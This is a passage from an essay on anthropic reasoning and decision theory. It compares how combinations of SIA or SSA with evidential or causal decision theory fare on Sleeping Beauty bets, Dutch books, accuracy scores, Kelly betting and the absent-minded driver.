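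In the post itself, Stuart Armstrong reads the behaviour more sympathetically. If the UN++ officials care about the *average* welfare of everyone who ever lives, the plan makes sense even at the ordinary odds of 90 per cent, because creating a vast number of people who are no worse off than usual will dilute the suffering from the bursts. Armstrong concludes that the apparent paradox comes from the oddness of caring about averages. This may justify the plan, but officials who adopt it for this reason will still expect the bursts. The justification doesn't help someone who accepts SSA as a rule about what to believe.

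### Copying a lottery winner

SIA has a similar problem, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a puzzle of this kind in 2009. A woman holds a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning. She arranges for a machine to copy her in her sleep if she wins, so that a billion people with her memories will wake in identical sealed rooms. If she loses, she will wake alone in such a room. Under SIA, anyone who wakes there should multiply the odds of a win by a billion:

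$$10^{-6}\times 10^{9}:1=1000:1$$

She will be 99.9 per cent sure that she has won, which is as sure as Adam was of his deer.

Carlsmith's defence of SIA relies on *when* she becomes sure that she has won. When she makes the arrangement, there is one of her whether or not the ticket will win, so she still puts her chances of winning at one in a million, and EDT gives her no reason to go ahead. She can foresee that she will probably wake up with a false belief, much as Beauty can foresee on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall. If someone removed all but one of the people before the doors opened, the one who remained would again put her chances at one in a million.

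She could try to correct the mistake by leaving a note in each room saying she has probably lost. But over a million lotteries, about one ticket would win, and the notes would mislead a billion people. Without the notes, just under a million people would wrongly think they had won. The notes are a good idea only if she doesn't care what her copies believe.

So far the asymmetry remains, because SSA distorts Adam's credence while he is choosing and SIA distorts the woman's only afterwards. But the two cases become more alike if the machine puts every copy in exactly the state she was in when she was deciding whether to make the arrangement. As she decides, she can't tell whether she is the original or one of a billion copies of a winner. Copies exist only if the original went ahead, and they all decide as she did. So her credence that the ticket wins is 99.9 per cent given that she goes ahead,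 and one in a million given that she doesn't. EDT with SIA now recommends the arrangement because going ahead is evidence that she has won, while CDT rejects it if it costs anything.

The problem is smaller for SIA reasoners. If the winning copies have to share a single prize of $1,000,000, each gets a tenth of a cent, and the arrangement isn't worth making. It is tempting only if every copy gets a full prize, or if the woman wants something that copying doesn't divide, such as the puppy's survival. Her expectation is also more often right. Only about one run in a million contains a winner, but over a million runs about 99.9 per cent of all the people who conclude that they have won are correct. An SSA reasoner may insist on counting runs instead of people, but Adam's expectation does badly by either count, since only one couple in a million gets a deer. Adam also knows exactly who he is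 and when he is living, while the woman's problem arises only if the machine duplicates the moment of choice itself.

An SSA reasoner with a broad reference class therefore has a reason to avoid EDT. That reason doesn't commit her to CDT, because functional decision theory also rejects Adam's resolution but recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It rejects the resolution because whether a deer appears doesn't depend on how he decides. For an SIA reasoner, the deer case is neither an objection to EDT nor an argument for it. Bostrom's stories appeared too late to explain why Lewis took both boxes.

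## Why betting arguments support the opposite pairing

Unlike Adam's resolution, an ordinary bet doesn't affect how many people there will be. This makes bets a cleaner way to compare the four combinations of views, because we can work out beforehand how much money each combination makes. In the simplest cases, SIA with CDT and SSA with EDT accept exactly the bets that make money on average. The two pairings said to go together, SIA with EDT and SSA with CDT, both do worse.

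### A bet at every waking

On Sunday the researchers tell Beauty that they will offer her the same bet every time she wakes. Each time she accepts, she loses h dollars if the coin landed heads and wins t dollars if it landed tails. They will settle up on Wednesday, and she wants to have as much money as possible on average. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she will make the same choice each time.

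The ex ante value of always accepting, judged on Sunday before the coin is tossed, is

$$\tfrac12(-h)+\tfrac12(2t)=t-\tfrac{h}{2}$$

Accepting is therefore a good policy if t is more than h/2. On Sunday, followers of all four combinations agree about this. Beauty's credence in heads is then 1/2 under both SIA and SSA with the minimal reference class. A policy she fixes on Sunday causes everything it is evidence for, so EDT and CDT value it equally. If she could sign a binding contract before going to sleep, it would not matter which combination she held.

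The combinations come apart when she wakes and has to decide again. Let p be her credence in heads at that point. If she is a causal decision theorist, she treats her choice at the other waking as something she can't influence. Let q be her credence that she accepts there, if there is another waking. Then

$$U(\text{accept})=-ph+(1-p)(t+qt)$$

$$U(\text{decline})=(1-p)\,qt$$

The winnings from the other waking appear in both lines and cancel, so she accepts if (1 − p)t is more than ph.

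If she is an evidential decision theorist, accepting now is a sure sign that she accepts at the other waking too. After tails, accepting goes with winning 2t and declining goes with winning nothing:

$$V(\text{accept})=-ph+(1-p)\,2t$$

$$V(\text{decline})=0$$

Beauty accepts if 2(1 − p)t is more than ph. Setting p = 1/3 for SIA and p = 1/2 for SSA gives the amount t must exceed for her to accept under each combination. The last two columns show how much she thinks accepting is worth when she would lose $12 on heads.

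| | Accepts if t is more than | Value if t = $4 | Value if t = $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | h/2 | −$2.00 | +$3.00 |
| SIA with CDT | h/2 | −$1.33 | +$2.00 |
| SSA with EDT | h/2 | −$2.00 | +$3.00 |
| SIA with EDT | h/4 | +$1.33 | +$8.00 |
| SSA with CDT | h | −$4.00 | −$1.50 |

When t is $4, an SIA reasoner who follows EDT accepts a bet that costs her $2 per run of the experiment on average. In a hundred runs she loses $12 about fifty times and wins $8 about fifty times. When t is $9, an SSA reasoner who follows CDT turns down a bet that would win her an average of $3 per run.

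Which of these two agents is too bold and which too timid depends on the side of the bet the researchers offer. When they offer the side that wins on heads and loses on tails, accepting is worthwhile if the prize for heads is more than twice the loss on tails. The SSA reasoner with CDT accepts whenever the prize exceeds the loss, so she now takes some bad bets. The SIA reasoner with EDT accepts only if the prize is more than four times the loss, so she misses some good ones. She bets like someone who can bet only once and thinks the probability of heads is 1/5. For SSA with CDT the equivalent probability is 1/2, and for the other two combinations it is 1/3.

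### Counting the wakings once

The same calculation works for any number of possible worlds and wakings. Let world w have prior probability P(w) and contain n wakings, and let x be what the bet pays at each of them. The ex ante value of accepting is

$$\sum_w P(w)\,n_w\,x_w$$

The number of wakings enters this sum once, because Beauty collects x each time she wakes. SIA puts n into her credence. EDT puts it into the value of the act, since her accepting now indicates that she wins or loses x on n occasions. Conitzer gives this as the intuition for why the two good combinations bet alike. Ignoring a positive constant that doesn't affect whether she accepts, the four combinations use these sums:

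| | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **SIA** | Σ P(w) n² x | Σ P(w) n x |
| **SSA, minimal class** | Σ P(w) n x | Σ P(w) x |

SIA with EDT counts the wakings twice, while SSA with CDT doesn't count them at all, and both errors grow with the number of wakings. Suppose tails brings ten wakings and heads brings one, and Beauty would lose $100 on heads. The bet is worth taking if it pays more than $10 per waking on tails. A reasoner who combines SIA with EDT accepts anything over $1, and one who combines SSA with CDT requires more than $100. At $2 per waking, the first reasoner loses $40 per run on average but expects a profit.

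So if people do tend to combine SIA with EDT and SSA with CDT, they tend toward the two combinations that lead to bad bets. They might do this because the two halves of each combination seem to express the same attitude. Someone who feels that her other wakings matter may let them affect both what she believes and how she values her acts, without noticing that either adjustment alone would have been enough. This is speculation about psychology, but it would explain how the tendency could exist even though it leads to bad bets.

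Double counting can also occur when the total number of observers is the same in every world. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes an example from Paul Christiano, in which someone gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 1/2. She checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the calculator shows that X is true. She can then take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. Since she should now be only 99 per cent confident of X, this looks like a terrible bet.

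The trouble arises if the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her, all with calculators, and she cares about their winnings as much as her own. If X is true, 0.99N of them see the same answer as she does, and if X is false, only 0.01N do. She expects the others who saw her answer to choose as she does. With a credence of 0.99 in X, EDT values accepting at

$$0.99\times 0.99N\times \$1-0.01\times 0.01N\times \$1000\approx \$0.88N$$

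so she accepts. Judged before anyone uses a calculator, the policy loses about $4.50 per copy:

$$\tfrac12\times 0.99\times \$1-\tfrac12\times 0.01\times \$1000\approx -\$4.50$$

She counts the calculator's answer twice, once in her credence and once in the number of copies who share her decision. She would therefore bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, the square of the 99 to 1 that the evidence supports. Christiano concludes that an evidential decision theorist should not update on her observations before deciding what to do. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues instead that she may update.

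Whether an SSA reasoner avoids the mistake depends on her reference class. With the minimal class, the calculator's answer leaves her credence in X at 1/2, since some copies see that answer whether or not X is true, and EDT then gives the right betting odds. With all the copies in the class, SSA raises her credence to 0.99, just as SIA does, and following EDT then means counting the answer twice. The minimal class works badly with CDT, though. A causal decision theorist who used it in this universe would ignore a 99 per cent reliable calculator and refuse to risk $2 to win $1 on its answer.

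### Bookmakers and Beauty

Researchers reached these results using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens. A bookmaker can turn an average loss like the ones above into a certain loss by adding a side bet on Sunday that spreads the loss evenly over heads and tails.

The bookmaker must not rely on Beauty's ignorance of what bets are on offer. Briggs illustrates this with an argument Joseph Halpern makes against thirders. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday he sells her one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which a causal thirder regards as fair. She loses $5 overall however the coin lands, but only if the second bet takes place once. If she knows that he offers it only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence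 in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If he also offers it on Tuesday, she wins $10 twice after tails and comes out $5 ahead.

Christopher Hitchcock avoided this problem in 2004. His bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and loses the same memories, so he never knows more than she does and has to offer the same bet at every waking. On Sunday he sells her a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking he sells her one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Adding a few cents to each prize makes her strictly prefer to accept.

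If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way, she loses $5 overall. A halfer seems bound to accept both bets, since each offers even odds on what she considers an even chance. A thirder declines the second bet because she expects to lose about $3.33 on it. Hitchcock concluded that Beauty should be a thirder.

Frank Arntzenius had already seen the gap in this argument in 2002, when he considered a similar set of bets. A halfer accepts Hitchcock's second bet only if she follows CDT. An evidential halfer reasons that if the coin landed tails, accepting now means that she loses $10 on both days:

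$$\tfrac12\times \$10+\tfrac12\times(-\$20)=-\$5$$

Beauty declines, so the Dutch book fails. Arntzenius made the point by comparing her to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly but both do better if neither does.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, defended Hitchcock against a different criticism, from Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, but agreed there were serious reasons to worry about his argument. They therefore constructed a new Dutch book in support of thirding. As Conitzer describes it, someone tells Beauty on Monday what day it is before offering her the second bet. She faces this choice only once, so EDT and CDT agree about what the bet is worth.

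This book works against Lewisian halfers. Their credence in heads is by then 2/3, so they will accept a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Together with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, it costs them $5 whatever happens. Double-halfers, whose credence is still 1/2, expect to lose $5 on the Monday bet and decline it. So the advice to evidential decision theorists to be halfers amounts to advice to be double-halfers or, in terms of SSA, to use the minimal reference class. If they used a reference class of all the wakings in the experiment, they would be open to Draper and Pust's book. Lewis, as a causal decision theorist, was open to both that book and Hitchcock's.

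Briggs completed the set with a Dutch book against evidential thirders. Beauty's Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and at each waking she gets a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the $5 twice because she expects to accept on both days, and gives tails a credence of 2/3, so the second bet looks fair:

$$\tfrac13\times(-\$20)+\tfrac23\times \$10=0$$

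An evidential thirder accepts the waking bet if a few cents are added. A causal thirder expects to lose $3.33 on the bet, an evidential halfer $5 and a causal halfer $7.50.

| Dutch book | On Sunday: heads / tails | Later: heads / tails | Final result: heads / tails | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | −15 / +15 | +10 / −10 at each waking | −5 / −5 | Causal halfers |
| Draper and Pust, with stakes to match | −15 / +15 | +10 / −20 once, after news that it is Monday | −5 / −5 | Lewisian halfers of either kind |
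| Briggs | +15 / −15 | −20 / +5 at each waking | −5 / −5 | Evidential thirders |

### A prisoner's dilemma between wakings

A causal halfer can accept that she will lose money on Hitchcock's bets and still deny that she has made a mistake. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz (2008) defends her with a two-player game.

Each player has a closed box. A coin toss has determined whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens her box keeps any money inside, but pays $40 if it is empty. She also pays $40 if the *other* player opens an empty box. Her average winnings are:

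| | The other player opens | The other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| She doesn't | −$20 | $0 |

Opening the box is worth $10 more than leaving it shut, whatever the other player does. But if both players open their boxes, each loses $10 on average, and both would have done better to leave them shut. Suppose the other player is her clone, and she is sure the clone will choose as she does. EDT tells her to leave the box shut, and CDT tells her to open it. Schwarz thinks CDT is right, even though pairs of causal decision theorists do worse than pairs of evidential ones.

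Beauty faces the same table if someone offers her a ticket at each waking that costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. As a halfer, she values buying at $10 more than not buying, whatever she does at the other waking. If she follows CDT, she buys, and loses $10 per run on average. A second ticket, sold on Sunday for $65, pays $140 on tails, so it is a good buy for anyone who thinks the coin is fair. If she buys both kinds of ticket, she loses $5 however the coin lands.

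Schwarz thinks this doesn't prove her irrational, just as an empty box doesn't prove a two-boxer irrational in Newcomb's problem. She does badly because she is in effect paired with another causal decision theorist, herself at the other waking. In the clone game, a causal decision theorist who has bought the second ticket and plays against an evidential decision theorist wins $15 on average.

A reader called Tyler replied that a rational person can't keep accepting a bet that loses her money, and that the two wakings, unlike the two players, belong to one person who wants to maximize her total winnings. Schwarz answered by supposing that it is rational for Beauty to refuse the ticket. If she is rational, she then knows that she also refuses it at the other waking. Buying it now would therefore mean buying it only once, for a gain of $60 or a loss of $40, which a halfer would regard as a good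 deal. So a causal halfer can't consistently think that she should refuse. Tyler agreed that CDT implies this, but still rejected CDT.

Schwarz's comparison makes it harder to accuse the causal halfer of inconsistency, but the two games differ in a way that matters for the pairing. Both players exist however the coin lands, so SIA leaves each player's credence in heads at 1/2 and can't save a causal decision theorist from losing to her clone. Beauty wakes more often after tails. If she accepts SIA, she values the $40 ticket at

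$$\tfrac13\times \$60-\tfrac23\times \$40\approx -\$6.67$$

and refuses it, while still following CDT. Her losses come from combining CDT with halfing, whereas the clones' losses come from CDT alone. A causal decision theorist who is happy to defend the clones' choice could still regard Beauty's losses as a reason to become a thirder.

### Briggs's proof that the good combinations are safe

A Dutch book against one combination doesn't show that the others are safe, since a different set of bets might exploit them. Briggs therefore also proved, under certain assumptions, that no Dutch book exists against a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

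The proof starts from what Briggs calls thirder odds. An agent bets at thirder odds if she accepts exactly the bets for which Σ P(w) n x is positive. Despite the name, she need not be a thirder, since an evidential halfer uses the same sum. If the terms of the bets are fixed on Sunday, such an agent cannot be made to lose money on both heads and tails. A package of bets that did this would have a negative ex ante value, but every bet she accepts has a positive ex ante value, so any package of them does too.

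Briggs's own proof also covers agents who learn something about the world between bets. It replaces the agent with an imaginary stand-in who bets only once in each possible world. The stand-in's stakes on each outcome are the agent's stakes multiplied by the average number of wakings if that outcome occurs, so winning $5 at each of two wakings becomes winning $10 once. The stand-in accepts the converted bets whenever the agent accepts the originals, so a bookmaker who could make a Dutch book against the agent could convert it into one against the stand-in. But Paul Teller had shown in 1973 that nobody can make a Dutch book against an ordinary bettor who updates in the usual way, so nobody can make one against the agent either.

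The result depends on three assumptions. Accepting a bet must have no effects apart from the bet's payoff, and it must not be evidence about the coin. Beauty must also be certain that she bets the same way at all wakings that feel alike. Briggs defends this last assumption by arguing that Beauty has the same beliefs, desires and method of deciding at each of them.

The two good combinations are not equally dependent on that certainty. Let c be the amount by which accepting now raises the probability that Beauty accepts at the other waking. It is 1 if she is certain to choose alike and 0 if her choices are unrelated. EDT then multiplies the winnings on tails by 1 + c instead of by 2, and the smallest acceptable t becomes

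$$\frac{h}{1+c}\ \text{ for SSA},\qquad \frac{h}{2(1+c)}\ \text{ for SIA}$$

The ex ante threshold stays at h/2 however strongly Beauty's choices are correlated, because each additional acceptance is worth the same amount. So if she stands to lose $12 on heads and c is 1/2, an evidential halfer refuses any bet that pays $8 or less on tails, although any bet that pays more than $6 is worth taking. A causal thirder still uses the correct threshold of h/2. If c is 0, EDT gives the same advice as CDT, and both evidential and causal halfers require more than $12. SSA with EDT therefore bets well only to the extent that Beauty's choices are correlated, while SIA with CDT bets well regardless of the correlation.

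Conitzer points out that Briggs also assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer's own Dutch book against EDT works by giving her different information at different wakings.

### Measuring accuracy

Betting arguments test beliefs by how much money a person makes by betting on them. Briggs also tested beliefs by their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a person's credence in a statement and its truth value (1 if true and 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.8 scores 0.04 if the coin landed heads and 0.64 if it landed tails.

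For a person who may wake more than once, there are two ways to work out an expected score. One adds up her scores at all the wakings in a world, and the other averages them. If Beauty's credence in heads at each waking is x, the two expected scores are

$$\text{Total}=\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\times 2x^2$$

$$\text{Average}=\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12x^2$$

The expected total is lowest when x is 1/3, and the expected average is lowest when x is 1/2. A thirder's expected total is about 0.333, which is better than a halfer's 0.375, but the halfer has the better expected average, 0.25 against about 0.278. Beauty can use this to decide what to believe only if she has some reason to care about the total and not the average, or the reverse.

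Briggs argues that whether Beauty should minimize her total or average inaccuracy depends on her decision theory. From a causal point of view, being inaccurate at one waking does not make her inaccurate at another, so each waking should count equally and she should minimize the total. From an evidential point of view, inaccuracy at one waking is a sure sign of the same inaccuracy at the others. Adding up the scores would then count the extra wakings too heavily, so she should minimize the average. This gives the same pairing as the betting argument.

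An evidential decision theorist should prefer averages because a good scoring rule should never reward a person for changing a credence without new evidence, and for an evidential decision theorist the total does. This argument at first looks weaker than the betting argument because, on Sunday, EDT and CDT agree about which credence would produce the lowest total and which the lowest average.

Take an evidential thirder who wants her total score to be as low as possible. On waking, she considers adopting some credence x in heads, knowing that she will have the same credence at the other waking if the coin landed tails. By her present lights the expected total is

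$$\tfrac13(1-x)^2+\tfrac23\times 2x^2$$

which is lowest when x is 1/5. She would like to drop her credence from 1/3 to 1/5, the very figure at which an evidential thirder bets. Once she has done so, the same reasoning tells her to drop it to 1/9, and so on toward zero. If she minimizes the average, the 2 disappears from the formula, and the best x is always the credence she already has.

A critic could still object that decision theory has no bearing on credences, because people don't choose their credences the way they choose bets. Briggs admits that the betting argument mixes practical and theoretical standards, but replies that the usual arguments for obeying the rules of probability do too.

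### Betting a share of one's wealth

Hitchcock and Briggs both assume that Beauty wants to maximize her average winnings in dollars. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that a sensible gambler wouldn't want this. Someone who repeatedly bets fixed sums on a fair coin at even odds will eventually run out of money, and adding a few cents to the prizes does little to protect her. Abramowitz therefore considers a Beauty who goes through the experiment many times, carries her wealth from each run into the next, and wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

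At each waking she bets a fraction b of her current wealth on tails at even odds, without knowing how much money she has. She may also bet a fraction a on tails each Sunday. Maximizing her *expected* wealth would mean staking everything every time. In a single run she would then have a 1/2 chance of multiplying her money by eight and a 1/2 chance of losing it all, so she would soon be bankrupt. Long-run growth depends instead on what happens over a typical mixture of heads and tails. After one run of each, her wealth has been multiplied by

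$$(1-a)(1+a)(1-b)(1+b)^2$$

The factor for winning at a waking is squared because she wakes twice after tails. The product is largest when a is 0 and b is 1/3, so she should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth at each waking. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, a gambler at even odds stakes a fraction of her wealth equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A gambler with credence 2/3 in tails and 1/3 in heads would therefore bet a third of her wealth on tails, which matches Beauty's best bet at each waking. Abramowitz concludes that Beauty should be a thirder.

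Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts a bet only if it improves her growth rate is immune to Dutch books, and shows how to construct one against a halfer who follows the same policy. In a version with round numbers, the Sunday bet doubles the halfer's wealth on tails and reduces it by 40 per cent on heads. At each waking she is offered a bet that increases her wealth by 50 per cent on heads and reduces it by 33 per cent on tails. If she considers the bets one at a time, she accepts each one, but she ends each run about 10 per cent poorer whichever way the coin lands.

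The words "one at a time" bring CDT in. Long-run growth depends on the logarithm of wealth, and the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up as dollars do. A causal decision theorist can therefore ignore what she does at the other waking, as before. An evidential halfer can't. She notices that if the coin landed tails, accepting the waking bet means losing 33 per cent twice, and she refuses it. When she chooses the size of her own bets, she maximizes

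$$\tfrac12\ln(1-b)+\tfrac12\times 2\ln(1+b)$$

and this is also largest when b is 1/3. Doing the same for the other combinations gives the following results.

| | Fraction of wealth bet on tails | Long-run growth per run |
|---|---|---|
| SIA with CDT | 1/3 | 8.9% |
| SSA with EDT | 1/3 | 8.9% |
| SIA with EDT | 3/5 | 1.2% |
| SSA with CDT | 0 | 0% |

Abramowitz's criticism of the earlier arguments thus does not undermine the pairing. A gambler who cares about long-run growth stakes less than one who cares about average winnings, but she still has to take the number of Beauty's wakings into account exactly once. If she is an evidential decision theorist, becoming a thirder would reduce her growth from 8.9 to 1.2 per cent.

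## How far the opposite pairing extends beyond simple bets

In all of these bets, what Beauty gains or loses at one waking does not depend on what she does at another. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls a problem additive if it has this feature and if her acts make no difference to how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. Conitzer proves that someone who combines SIA with CDT gets the highest possible average winnings in every additive problem, even if her wakings feel different. But many problems are not additive, since the value of an act can depend on what the agent does on another occasion that she can't tell apart from this one.

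### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example is the absent-minded driver. *The Absent-Minded Driver* recounts that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997. A driver is traveling at night along a road with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

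If she always exits, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. She can do better by leaving the choice to chance, for example by rolling a die at each intersection. If she continues with probability p, the ex ante value of her policy is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

This is largest when p is 2/3, and the policy is then worth 4/3.

Will she still want to follow this policy when she reaches an intersection? Suppose she accepts SIA. In 300 drives she reaches the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so she gives them credences of 3/5 and 2/5. If she also follows CDT, she holds fixed what she does at the other intersection. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Continuing is worth 1 at the second. At the first, it takes her on to the second, where she will exit one time in three and continue two times in three, for an average of 2. So

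$$U(\text{exit})=\tfrac35\times 0+\tfrac25\times 4=\tfrac85$$

$$U(\text{continue})=\tfrac35\times 2+\tfrac25\times 1=\tfrac85$$

She is indifferent, so she has no reason to overrule the die. In this sense the best policy is stable for her.

An evidential decision theorist who uses SSA with the minimal reference class reaches the same policy more directly. Every drive passes at least one intersection, so reaching one does not change her credences about how the whole drive will go. She expects to use the same p at both intersections. She therefore values each p at 4p − 3p², as she did before setting off, and chooses 2/3.

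The other two combinations lead to different choices. Every drive with a nonzero payoff reaches two intersections, so an SIA reasoner gives those drives double weight. If she follows EDT, she values p at 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is largest when p is about 0.53. An SSA reasoner who divides her credence in each two-intersection drive evenly between the intersections has credence p/2 that she is at the second. If she follows CDT, she is indifferent between continuing and exiting only when p is about 0.74.

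| | Continues with probability | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| SIA with CDT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SSA with EDT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SIA with EDT | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| SSA with CDT | 0.74 | 1.32 |

The case is often called a paradox, partly because the driver's expectations seem to change for no reason. Before setting off, she expects 4/3 from the best policy. At an intersection, she expects 8/5 from the same policy if she uses SIA, although she always knew she would reach one. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. The expectation rises because SIA gives double weight to drives with two intersections. A halfer who uses the minimal class still expects 4/3.

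### Taylor's result and Oesterheld's counterpart

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits Piccione and Rubinstein with showing that the best policy is compatible with CDT and a general form of thirding whenever the agent's choices are linked only through exact copies of her situation. Jessica Taylor proved a similar result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Taylor's agent moves through a series of states and knows only what she currently observes. Her policy gives the probability of each act after each observation. Under SIA, she weights each state that fits her observation by the number of times she expects to pass through it.

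Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every act it might select has the highest expected value by these weights, given that the agent follows the policy at all other times. Every policy with the highest ex ante value is locally optimal. So an agent who adopts the best policy and then reasons by SIA and CDT at each step will never find a reason to depart from it.

The proof considers a tiny change in the policy. If the driver raises p slightly, her behaviour changes slightly at each intersection. The effect on the ex ante value is the sum of the effects at the two intersections, each weighted by how often she gets there. SIA uses the same weights, and CDT considers the same changes one at a time. In her case,

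$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(4p-3p^2\right)=4-6p=(1+p)\left[U(\text{continue})-U(\text{exit})\right]$$

where 1 + p is the number of intersections she expects to reach. If she preferred continuing, a slightly higher p would raise the ex ante value, so her policy could not already be the best.

Caspar Oesterheld proved the counterpart for SSA with EDT in a comment on Taylor's post. Suppose that a possible history h, with outcome u(h), contains k moments at which the agent makes her present observation. SSA with the minimal class divides the probability of h equally among those moments. Since she expects to follow the same policy at all of them, each share goes with the same outcome, and adding up the shares restores the original probability:

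$$\sum_h k_h\times\frac{P(h)}{k_h}\times u(h)=\sum_h P(h)\,u(h)$$

The first sum omits histories in which she never makes the observation. This doesn't change how she ranks policies, because what she would do after an observation can't affect whether she makes it at least once. Oesterheld concedes that dividing the probability and adding it up again is mathematically pointless. Its only purpose is to give the evidential decision theorist beliefs about where she is.

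### Stable policies that are not the best

A policy can be locally optimal without being the best, so the argument from Taylor's theorem does not work in reverse. Wei Dai made this objection in a comment on *cdt edt udt*. Suppose the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for driving past both. She should always continue. But if her policy is always to exit, and she reasons by SIA and CDT, she is certain that she is at the first intersection, since she never gets any further. If she continued just this once, she would exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gets her 1, so the policy is stable.

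Even the worst policy passes the test. With these payoffs, the ex ante value is 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4. The slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a driver who uses SIA and CDT and continues a quarter of the time values both options at 0.8 and sees no reason to change.

An evidential halfer avoids both traps. She takes continuing now as a sign that she would continue at the next intersection, so continuing is worth 2 to her. The two good pairs are therefore not equivalent, although they lead to the same simple bets. *cdt edt udt* originally treated them as equal to each other and to an early version of updateless decision theory. A correction added after Dai's objection ranks updateless decision theory first, then SSA with EDT, then SIA with CDT, by how well each coordinates an agent's choices.

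Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formalized this ranking for games in which a single player forgets what she once knew. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues restate the result in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023): every policy with the highest ex ante value is stable for an evidential double-halfer, and every policy that is stable for an evidential double-halfer is stable for a causal thirder, but neither converse holds.

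Their example begins with a choice between L, C and R. If the player chooses L, she faces the same choice again and can't tell that she has already made it. Choosing R leads to a choice between X and Y. She wins 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for the sequence R, Y, and nothing for any other sequence.

| Policy | Ex ante value | Stable for an evidential double-halfer | Stable for a causal thirder |
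|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C, with X planned if the choice arises | 0 | No | Yes |

A causal thirder who plans to choose C sees that changing one choice can't win the 5, which requires both an L and an R. An evidential double-halfer considers changing what she does both times she faces the choice, so she switches to an even mixture of L and R. But she can still get stuck on R and Y, because doing better would require changing what she does at two choices that look different, and this version of EDT has her revise only one at a time.

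According to Tewolde and colleagues, the two pairs have the same stable policies in any game where a player never faces the same situation twice in a single run. They also prove that finding the best policy is computationally hard in general. But the causal thirder's stable policies are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so a program can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements.

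Taylor's guarantee also requires that the driver be able to randomize. With the original payoffs, a driver who must always do the same thing does best by always continuing. Under this policy, she is equally likely to be at either intersection, so a causal decision theorist values exiting at 2 and continuing at 1. She abandons the plan, exits at the first intersection and gets nothing. In *Sleeping Newcomb*, Cremin (2026) compares this conflict between planning and thirder reasoning to Newcomb's problem. He finds that randomizing always resolves the conflict for a single agent, but that the conflict can remain when several agents wake different numbers of times.

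When several policies are stable, the agent still needs a way to choose the best one. In the standard treatment of the driver, Robert Aumann and colleagues assume that she can coordinate with herself at the other intersection. Cremin drops this assumption in *Sleeping Beauty Loses Her Magic Psychic Powers*.

Conitzer shows that the difficulty does not depend on disputed credences. In the Three Awakings game, there is no coin toss, and Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. At the end she receives $200 if she never pressed Right, $300 if she pressed it once, nothing if she pressed it twice and $100 if she pressed it three times. If she believes that she presses the same button at the other two wakings, then whichever button it is, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left. A causal decision theorist therefore always presses Right and receives $100, while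 an evidential decision theorist always presses Left and receives $200. Halfers and thirders agree that each day has a probability of 1/3, so switching between SIA and SSA would not help the causal decision theorist.

Letting her randomize helps only from some starting points. Pressing Right about 15 per cent of the time is stable and worth $221 on average, but always pressing Right is also stable.

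### Which kind of halfing the results need

Evidential decision theorists who want these guarantees must be double-halfers, because Draper and Pust's Dutch book works against Lewisian halfers. Ackermans counts Lewis, Bradley and Schwarz among the Lewisian halfers, and Bostrom and Briggs among the double-halfers.

The term "double-halfer" describes a pair of answers to one puzzle but doesn't specify how to answer others. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) examines the most natural way to extend it, the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, a person gives probability zero to every possible world that her evidence rules out and rescales the rest, keeping their ratios the same. The number of moments in a remaining world that match her evidence does not affect its probability. SSA with the minimal class and Neal's rule both give these probabilities. Oesterheld's results and those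 of Tewolde and colleagues use this kind of halfing.

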